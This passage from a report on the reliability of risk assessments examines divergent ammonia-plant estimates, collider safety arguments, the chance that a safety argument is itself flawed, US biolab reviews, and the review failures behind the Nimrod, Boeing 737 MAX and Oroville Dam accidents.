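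The other five teams' estimates differ by a factor of only 40. But if those teams left out trucks that drive off while connected, their estimates may be the ones that are too low.

The teams also disagreed about the damage. If a ship's tank ruptured and ammonia poured onto the water, some teams expected 8% of it to evaporate and others up to 60%. Their estimates of how far away the gas could still kill 1% of people in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed while the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that part of the roof gave way.

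These differences matter because planners use the distances to decide where people may build. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, planners would keep homes 570 metres away if they used one team's result and 3,800 metres away if they used another's.

The six teams agreed more closely on the order of the accidents, and all of them ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely. This fits Lewis and colleagues' defence of fault trees as a way to rank dangers. But in the recalculation, two of the six teams no longer ranked the burst tank last. The team that counted barriers had ranked the accidents quite differently from the start, because it did not consider how strong each barrier was.

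An older European exercise on the reliability of technical systems had already shown that analysts are overconfident. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, each team gave an error range much narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. An operator who commissions only one assessment therefore gets error bars that leave out most of the disagreement between teams.

A second team that reaches a different estimate can show that the first is unreliable, but not which of the two is right. If the teams then agree because they have adopted common assumptions, their answer is not necessarily more accurate. Six teams told to assume that a pipe is 10 metres long will agree on its length even if it is really 900 metres.

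### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

The ammonia plant's analysts at least had records of broken pipes and burst tanks. The accidents people feared at particle colliders could happen only once, so nobody could estimate their rate from experience.

The dispute began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways such a machine might do worldwide harm. First, empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Second, a collision might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a third type of quark besides the two found in ordinary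 nuclei. If strangelets were stable and attracted nuclei, one could convert the whole Earth into the same material. Third, a collision might create a black hole.

Physicists answered by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. Because the Moon has survived, they argued, such collisions must be safe, or at least very rarely dangerous. Hut and Rees first used this argument in 1983, against the fear that a collision could destabilise empty space.

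The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is incomplete evidence that colliders are safe. When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be almost at rest and has much longer to react with the matter around it. In 1999 Dar and colleagues tried to account for this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets that formed, and new stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, those stars would explode, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From the observed rate, the physicists calculated that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. Their analysis became a key part of the collider's safety report.

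In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how people used bounds of this kind. He argued that a small probability is not reassuring by itself when the harm is so large, and that the risk should be judged by the expected number of deaths. Ord and colleagues take the world's population as 6.5 billion, so a probability of 2 in a billion gives 13 expected deaths per year of operation, without counting future generations. No laboratory would propose an experiment that was likely to kill 13 bystanders a year. The true risk could have been far smaller or zero, since 2 in a billion was an upper limit, but anyone who relied on the limit alone was implicitly accepting a risk of up to that size. Ord and colleagues note that Kent also found places where versions of the 1999 paper and the Brookhaven report misstated the probabilities.

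In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different problem. People can exist only on a planet that has survived. Even if natural collisions destroyed almost every planet, the few remaining observers would all see a planet with a long, peaceful past. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence that such collisions are safe than it seems.

The objection is strongest for the fear that empty space is unstable, since a disaster that travels at the speed of light would give no warning and leave no witnesses. It is much weaker against Dar and colleagues' limit on strangelets, because people on Earth could still exist and count the explosions if stars blew up elsewhere in the galaxy.

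Tegmark and Bostrom also used the Earth's age to repair the argument. If disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that disasters are rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> per year. This estimate depends on a complicated model of when planets formed, but it is lower than the 1999 figure, so the safety report's conclusion held even though its argument was incomplete.

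The flaw went undetected for about six years, and RHIC was running for five of them. Two outsiders then published the flaw and its repair together, so there was no further delay before it was corrected.

By then attention was moving to a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The main worry was that it would create tiny black holes. Physicists had assumed that any such black hole would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. Some had proposed using colliders to test whether this radiation exists. Critics reasonably asked how a safety argument could assume something that the experiment might test.

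In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis that did not rely only on black holes evaporating, and CERN's safety report of that year drew on it. Mangano worked at CERN, so this was not an independent re-check. They showed that several different theories predict rapid evaporation, then considered what would happen if black holes were stable. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and an electrically charged one would have stopped inside the Earth long ago and done its damage. The natural ones could have passed harmlessly through the planet while slow ones from a collider stayed behind only if black holes quickly lost their charge. On current physics, black holes that can't evaporate are unlikely to be able to lose their charge either.

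Finally, Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that were both stable and neutral. In some versions of the theory, such a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will otherwise last. In the others, it would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap it, but astronomers have observed white dwarfs that have survived far longer than this would allow. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

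The white dwarf argument answered the critics' point about Hawking radiation. It also largely avoided Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, since people could exist in a universe whose white dwarfs had disappeared, and would notice. Kent's objection remained, because nobody had agreed on an acceptable level of expected deaths or on how to count future generations. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit lowers expected deaths from 13 a year to less than one in 150 years, but Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, so their result can't be converted into expected deaths.

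### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a more general complaint. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Readers need a probability that also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the disaster can happen in two ways that never overlap:

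P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one of them multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Each term can therefore be split:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that the report supplies. Suppose that it is 10<sup>-9</sup>, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

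P(X) = 10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>

The answer is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table shows how much different changes to the example would affect the answer.

| Change to the example | P(X) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million |
| The report gives 10<sup>-12</sup> instead of 10<sup>-9</sup> | 1 in 1 million |
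| A flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster | 1 in 500 million |
| A second argument, just as reliable and fully independent, supports the same conclusion | 1 in 500 million |
| The second argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed whenever the first is | 1 in 10 million |

More precise calculation does not help here. A second argument helps a great deal, but much less if both can fail for the same reason, as with the two reactor pumps. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for having each stage of their analysis address the possibility that the previous one was wrong.

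If a report puts the chance of a disaster at nearly 100%, the formula also implies that doubt about its argument should lower the estimate. A small chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of around 10%.

The formula gives uncomfortable results for colliders. Dar and colleagues' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times their upper limit on the risk of disaster. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word.

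That figure is the weakest part of their case. A disaster can be unlikely even if the argument for safety is flawed. To destroy the Earth, the LHC would have to be able to make black holes, and they would have to last and grow quickly. All three conditions would still be doubtful if somebody found a mistake in the calculation about white dwarfs. As the table shows, lowering the chance of disaster given a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million removes almost all of the extra risk. Nobody can measure that chance, so the formula is more useful for showing that a published 10<sup>-9</sup> is too precise than for calculating a replacement.

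Ord and colleagues reply to two other objections. The first is that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it. The second is that their own argument might be flawed. They point out that even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the estimate in the example still rises from 10<sup>-9</sup> to about 10<sup>-7</sup>.

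### How often arguments are flawed

The argument by Ord and colleagues depends on the chance that a risk assessment is flawed. They say there are no reliable statistics on this, so they use evidence from other fields. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest errors accounted for 62% of retractions from 1982 to 2002. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

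None of these rates applies directly to safety reports, because biomedical research is messier than physics and risk analysts have more time to check their calculations than hospital staff do. Many errors are also harmless. Those in the two journals were mostly rounding and copying mistakes. The formula uses the rate of flaws serious enough to make the stated probability worthless, which is lower than the overall error rate.

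Other differences suggest that safety reports are more likely than journal papers to contain errors. A typical report is long, and its conclusion depends on every step being correct. If analysts make a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations, an estimate Ord and colleagues consider reasonable, then a chain of 30 calculations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Retraction is also a poor guide to flaws in official reports, because agencies seldom withdraw them. Even WASH-1400, despite its flaws, would not appear in a count of retractions.

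The closest match among their examples is Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test. Designers at the Los Alamos laboratory predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left one form of lithium out of their model, and it turned out to supply much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. A single case can't show how often such flaws occur, but this one shows that a model can be seriously flawed even when its builders are leading experts in a hard science and know that the stakes are high.

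Errors can also last a long time in work that many people use. For more than 30 years, biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very long lists.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team tries to estimate it objectively. On their evidence, a long safety report that nobody outside has checked probably has a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw.

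### The Boston laboratory

In the 2000s the US government planned two laboratories for dangerous infectious diseases, both with rooms at biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment. Outside reviewers from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US national academies of science and engineering, checked the safety reports.

The first was at Boston University, in a densely populated part of the city. Local opponents went to court, and in July 2006 a Massachusetts court threw out the state's approval of the environmental report, according to the National Research Council. Comments from the judge in a separate federal case led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, to write a further risk assessment. *NIH botched biolab safety study* (Grens, 2007) reported that this assessment concluded in July 2007 that Boston was the safest of three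 possible sites. On 23 August, NIH announced in the Federal Register (2007) that the public could obtain copies.

The Massachusetts government asked the council for a review instead of relying on NIH's word. The council's committee could put questions to NIH. In *National Institutes of Health's Technical Clarification Responses to Questions*, the agency explained why it had not considered a deliberate release and warned that it might amend its answers because time had been short.

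The National Research Council published *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* on 29 November 2007, between four and five months after NIH had reached its conclusion and 98 days after the Federal Register notice. The council found that NIH had not developed its worst-case scenarios thoroughly or compared the three sites adequately. It traced part of the problem to the choice of diseases to study. NIH had worked with local residents to choose them, which the committee commended, but the resulting list did not represent the worst case. It needed diseases that spread easily from person to person. Crowding matters most for those diseases, so a comparison between a crowded city and a less crowded site means little without them.

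Correcting the errors took much longer than finding them. In March 2008 the director of NIH still said that all the analyses so far showed "extremely low" risks, although the National Research Council had found those analyses inadequate four months earlier. He also set up a panel of outside experts, and the council reconvened its committee at his request to advise on what further studies should cover. The council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010) judged the new plans suitable before there were any results. In a 2011 report with the same title, at least three years after its first review, the committee was still advising on the replacement assessment.

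The arrangement let the committee catch mistakes before NIH built an assessment on them. But the committee had also helped shape the work it would later judge, and NIH, the assessment's author, was now requesting its advice.

### The Kansas laboratory

The second laboratory, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, was for studying animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as its site. It would replace an ageing laboratory on an island off New York. GAO's *Biological Research* (2009) explains why a site in cattle country caused concern: nearly every animal exposed to the foot-and-mouth virus becomes infected, the United States had not had an outbreak since 1929, and its farmers sold $140 billion of livestock a year.

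GAO had found fault with the department's analysis of how the virus might spread. Congress responded by ordering a new risk assessment for the site and an independent evaluation by the National Research Council. According to the council, the law blocked construction spending in the meantime. The council's committee sent the department a private preliminary letter on 26 March 2010, which the council later printed as an appendix, and published its full review the same year.

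The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. The department's own estimates implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. That figure covered only the two most dangerous routes, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. The council's committee thought the assessment might still understate the risk, because it left out the daily cleaning of the rooms for large animals, the nearby university veterinary clinics and football stadium, and the staff who would move between university buildings.

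Congress ordered a revision and a second review, and again blocked the construction money. The department supplied its updated assessment in February 2012. The second review was out by 15 June, about four months later, when Infection Control Today covered it in *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012).

The department now put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, counting 142 possible events, including tornadoes and earthquakes. The estimated annual risk fell by a factor of about 1,100, from about 1 in 42 (equivalent to 70% over 50 years) to 1 in 46,000. The new assessment covered far more events than the old one and counted any release of the virus, not only those that led to an outbreak, and both changes should have raised the estimate.

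The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new version a substantial improvement and accepted that more detailed building plans might explain part of the fall in estimated risk. The committee attributed much of the rest to optimistic assumptions. With little evidence, the department had assumed that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer errors than people with similar skills in similar workplaces. It had also underestimated how much infectious material would be available to escape and ignored ways one failure makes another more likely.

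Moderately optimistic inputs produce a large error when analysts multiply them. If four inputs are each five times too low, the result is 625 times too low. The committee warned about this effect and noted that the department had described its values as conservative.

Other errors overstated the risk. The department treated earthquakes and tornadoes as about 20 times more likely to release the virus than everyday operations. For earthquakes, it had used a type of slow shaking that mainly affects tall buildings, although the laboratory would be low. That choice alone raised the hazard by a factor of perhaps 20. The department also assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus, however strong the building was.

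If natural disasters made up 20/21 of the total, the department's figures imply a chance of roughly one in a million per year of a release caused by human error or equipment failure. Two years earlier, the department had named human error as the most likely cause, and the council's first committee had agreed. Hospital staff get about one medication dose in a hundred wrong, so the new figure would need very strong evidence. But the reviewers could not reproduce many of the results from the methods and data provided.

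The committee concluded that the updated assessment was still an insufficient basis for judging the risks. It did not extend this criticism to the building plans, which were then 65% complete and appeared sound.

The council had now found all three laboratory assessments inadequate, a far higher rate than one flawed argument in 1,000. But each had already drawn criticism or lawsuits before the council saw it, so the three were not a random sample. The council's test was also stricter than the formula's, because an assessment can be inadequate even when the laboratory is safe.

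The council found that the department had still not shown the risks to be low. This did not by itself stop the project, because the law that held back the construction money did not require a favourable review.

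## Required reviews that missed the flaw: Nimrod, the Boeing 737 MAX and Oroville Dam, 2002–2019

The National Research Council's reviewers found fault with the Boston and Kansas laboratory assessments before any accident had happened. Regulations also required checks on the British military's Nimrod aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, but those checks missed serious flaws that accidents later exposed. The aircraft accidents killed 360 people, and the accident at the dam forced 188,000 to leave their homes.

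### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. In December 2007 the defence secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009.

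Regulations introduced in September 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Nimrod's safety case was prepared from 2001 to 2005 and concluded that the aircraft was safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the manufacturer's fee at several hundred thousand pounds and said that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the safety case and few there knew it existed.

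Anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen that the work was unfinished. BAE's engineers had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning they had not shown that these were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had not rated the risk. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. In the review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately kept the number of unresolved hazards from its customer. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the job was complete.

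QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of the reports. They had never settled their role as adviser, and the project team had not properly appointed anyone to audit the safety case. The project team also failed to read the reports carefully. It then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But he thought fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, and British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989. The first 20 years of flying therefore provided little evidence about the danger that probably destroyed XV230.

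Two warnings could have prompted a closer look. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Six years earlier, the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had reviewed the fleet and warned that low staffing and declining experience threatened its safety. Haddon-Cave recounts in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of his review, that officials dismissed those concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry later abolished the inspectorate and ended full airworthiness audits during a long series of budget cuts and reorganisations.

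BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But British and American accident investigators confirmed the official inquiry's main conclusions about the fire. Even if those conclusions were wrong, BAE had left a catastrophic hazard unassessed. Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is harder to prove, since the ministry would also have had to act on it in time.

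The Nimrod safety case stood for 8 to 20 months before the crash, depending on when in 2005 the project team finished it. The hot pipe had been in the aircraft since about 1969, so the flaw went undetected for about 37 years. Investigators identified the probable physical cause within seven months of starting work, but the safety case was not publicly corrected until the review, three years and two months after the crash.

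### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing applied for approval of the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. The size and position of the MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make it fly like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

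On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected one faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall, which led MCAS to push the nose down. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the redesign (2021) were that MCAS had relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and repeat its command.

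The FAA certifies aircraft partly through the manufacturer's own staff. Under a scheme called organization designation authorization, some Boeing employees could approve design changes on the FAA's behalf. The FAA kept overall responsibility and decided which parts of the work to examine itself.

After the second crash, the FAA asked an outside panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification of the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. None of the FAA's members had worked on the certification. The panel met for four weeks in total, questioned FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks with certification records held by Boeing. It published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

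The panel found that the FAA was not involved enough, and did not know enough about MCAS, to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the aircraft. Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority (Insurance Journal, 2019). More specialists might not have been enough, because the panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots (PBS, *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX*, 2019).

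Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it during the programme to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. In his covering letter, Hart described this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. He asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the possible unintended consequences.

A change like this can invalidate an earlier safety assessment even if the software has no new bugs. Engineers rate a failure by how much harm it could do, and regulators require stronger protection against the worst failures. If a function can move the tail only slightly, pilots may have plenty of time to correct a false command caused by a faulty sensor. If engineers later let the function move the tail further, or operate when the aircraft is closer to the ground, the same fault can become far more dangerous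 than its original rating assumed.

The rating also depends on how quickly pilots will recognise the fault and respond correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on recognition and reaction times needed updating. Its members questioned whether certification adequately accounted for pilots who are startled, face several alarms at once and have never trained for the failure. They recommended designs that remove or reduce a hazard and rely as little as possible on the crew to save the aircraft.

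The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash, nine days later, was to order flight manual changes telling pilots what to do if the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, moved without their command. This procedure was quicker to issue than a redesign, but it still depended on pilots carrying it out in time, which was one of the assumptions in doubt. The MAX kept flying, and the Ethiopian crash came four months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States on 13 March 2019.

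The rule for modified aircraft helps explain how a flawed system could pass. Boeing had to assess the parts it changed and any others those changes affected. Unaffected parts could stay under older standards, so the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 onward. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes. But the process did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, or how the crew would cope with them.

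The detection lag, from certification to the first crash, was just under 20 months. The grounding came four and a half months after that crash, and the panel's report followed seven months after the grounding.

### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in California has two spillways. Operators normally release water through gates into a long concrete chute, the service spillway. If the lake rises too high, water flows over a concrete weir and down a bare hillside, the emergency spillway. On 7 February 2017 part of the chute broke up, and the water tore a crater in the ground beneath it. Operators then restricted the flow through the damaged chute, and the lake rose over the emergency weir for the first time. The water was only 1.6 feet deep at the crest, but it eroded the hillside so quickly that officials ordered an evacuation on 12 February. Water News Network's *Final Verdict on Oroville Dam* reports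 that 188,000 residents were evacuated.

The federal regulator required the owner of Oroville Dam, the California Department of Water Resources (DWR), to commission an outside investigation. DWR asked two professional societies to recommend investigators. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) took nine months and traced the failure to the 1960s.

According to someone the team interviewed, the main spillway designer had come straight from a postgraduate course and had never designed a spillway. The team compared the chute with 110 others designed between 1955 and 1975. Oroville's was around or somewhat below the middle of the range. The major exception was its drainage pipes, which stuck up into the concrete slab and left 7 inches or less of concrete above them, although the slab was meant to be at least 15 inches thick. Only about 8% of the other designs had drains in the slab, and those drains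 took up less of its thickness.

Builders then weakened the design by widening the drains from 4 to 6 inches and laying parts of the chute on weathered, soil-like rock that the specifications required them to remove. The wider drains apparently came from an earlier review. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) quotes the forensic team's account of an April 1966 consultants' meeting that led to doubts about whether the drainage was adequate. DWR responded with larger pipes in a herringbone pattern, which were meant to improve the drainage but also took up more of the slab.

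Cracks appeared above the drains in Oroville Dam's spillway chute within a month after builders poured the concrete. In 1969, when the spillway first operated, inspectors called the large flows from the drains "mystifying" and correctly suspected that water was leaking through the slab. But inspectors came to regard both the cracks and the flows as normal. The California Department of Water Resources (DWR) repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013. Regulators did not review the last two repairs, because they and DWR treated such work as routine maintenance.

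DWR, the state dam-safety division and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) inspected the dam regularly. Inspectors often looked at the chute from a platform at the top, where they could not see its steep section. Outside consultants also did a broader review about every five years from 1973 to 2014. They gathered a lot of information but mostly looked for changes since the last review. The forensic team found no record that anyone had ever examined the chute's design, construction and performance together in detail. KQED reported that the team had urged dam owners in an earlier memo to compare their original designs with current practice.

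### How a wrong description of the rock survived

Geologists had described the ground correctly before construction. In 1962 they reported very uneven weathering, tens of feet deep in places, and warned that vulnerable rock should be protected where erosion would be critical. Their detailed drilling logs appeared in interim reports in 1962 and 1964. DWR left the logs out of the final geological report, whose opening description of hard, dense rock made the site sound excellent when read on its own.

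The emergency spillway got little scrutiny at first. In 1963 a board of consultants agreed that DWR needed to do almost nothing to limit erosion below it. Hendron and colleagues connect that decision to an estimate that the spillway would operate about once in 800 years. At that rate, the chance of its being used at least once in 50 years is about 6%. But if the estimate counted only large floods, it left out the possibility that the main spillway would break, which is what led to water flowing over the emergency spillway's weir in 2017.

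In the early to mid-2000s, outside groups challenged Oroville Dam's emergency spillway during the dam's relicensing, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked the California Department of Water Resources (DWR) to investigate. DWR's brief 2005 memo repeated the final geological report's description almost word for word and concluded that the rock "will not erode". Drilling logs attached to the memo showed fairly deep weathering. FERC received both documents, but the forensic team found no sign that its staff had noticed the contradiction.

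In a 2009 study, DWR estimated how much of the hillside would wash away. Its staff cited the 2005 memo and assumed 3 to 4 feet of loose material over solid rock, although a table in the study listed weathered material down to 36.5 feet. In 2014 a group that met to list ways the dam could fail accepted the same description. The group identified roughly the failure that would begin in the chute three years later, but set it aside because its members believed that the rock would resist erosion and that a broken chute would not release the whole lake. They had also seen repairs that looked sound, and may have thought these dated from 2009 when some were only a year old.

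The group may have been right that the lake would stay behind the dam, but it wrongly treated any lesser failure as unimportant. The 2017 emergency did not release the lake, but the threat that it might forced nearby towns to evacuate.

Repeated reviews provide much less protection when each one relies on the one before. Suppose nine reviewers examine a structure, and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they all work from the original evidence and miss things independently, there is a 4% chance that all nine will miss it. If the other eight accept the first reviewer's conclusion, that chance is 70%. Each added approval also makes the file more persuasive to later readers.

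The correct information was available throughout, but nobody had re-analysed the original data in time. During the emergency, DWR's engineers and geologists went back to the old records, recognised in less than a week that the rock was poor, and argued against letting water over the emergency weir. Managers kept the flow through the chute low because they were more worried about flooding the power plant.

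Experts still disagree about how the chute first broke. The Independent Forensic Team thought it most likely that water entered through cracks and joints and lifted the slab. FERC's panel, led by Hendron, thought it equally plausible that water had washed away soil under the slab for decades until the slab sagged into the gap and fast-flowing water caught its raised edge. Both explanations involve the cracked slab and the poor foundation, so the disagreement does not change what the reviewers had missed.

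The weaknesses in Oroville's spillway chute went undetected for 48 years after it first operated, and the 2005 memo stood for about 12 years. The forensic team published its full report 11 months after the failure.

### Why the checks failed

| | Nimrod | 737 MAX | Oroville Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Aircraft's hazards were tolerable | Aircraft met the applicable standards | Chute was in good condition and the rock would not erode |
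| **Checkers** | QinetiQ and the ministry's project team | Boeing employees with FAA authority, and the FAA | DWR's consultants, state inspectors and FERC |
| **What they examined** | Handover presentations, but not the full reports | Mainly changed parts, with little FAA attention to MCAS | Mainly visible condition and recent changes |
| **Trigger** | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| **Detection lag** | 8–20 months for the safety case, 37 years for the hot pipe | Just under 20 months | 12 years for the 2005 memo, 48 years for the chute |
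| **Correction lag** | 3 years 2 months | 4½ months to the US grounding | 11 months |

Payment and appointment mattered most at Boeing, where the people approving the design worked for the company that wanted it approved. By this report's definition, their approval was not an independent re-check. QinetiQ was less independent than the word suggests, because it was advising the same project team that wanted the safety case finished. But money does not explain every failure. FERC did not work for DWR and still accepted the 2005 memo. The Nimrod project team was BAE's customer and had good reason to want the work it paid for done well, yet it also failed to read the reports carefully.

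The reviews' limited scope better explains the Oroville failure and part of the MAX case. At Oroville, inspectors could describe a crack accurately for decades without asking what caused it. Boeing could show that each changed part of the MAX met its own requirements without testing how the crew would respond to several warnings at once. Hart's panel and the forensic team separately concluded that complying with regulations does not guarantee safety.

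Audits have the same weakness when auditors check only procedure. The British inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors usually followed the paper trail and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave pointed out that these criticisms were already public when BAE and the ministry were preparing the Nimrod safety case. QinetiQ's sign-off was worse than a procedural audit because its staff had not read the papers.

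Changes after approval were a problem in all three cases. Boeing made MCAS more powerful, builders enlarged Oroville's drains, and manufacturers added hot ducting and refuelling equipment to the Nimrod in 1979 and 1989. Each change may have looked small. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve every change without noticing how far the design has moved from the last version examined as a whole.

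### The case for delegated and periodic review

The strongest practical argument for delegation is that manufacturers understand their own systems. Hart's panel found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS, PBS reported. If the agency had taken all the work back from Boeing, it would have given the job to people who knew less about the aircraft. The panel did not recommend ending delegation, but asked the FAA to consider making it less bureaucratic so that FAA and manufacturers' engineers could communicate more easily.

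Haddon-Cave also recommended that the armed services and their regulator write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the aircraft's crews and mechanics. This would supply the practical knowledge that the Nimrod safety case lacked. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but someone else would still need to check it.

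Aviation's safety record supports the existing system. In 2019 Hart put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Delegated certification was part of the system that produced this record, so it is hard to argue that delegation usually fails.

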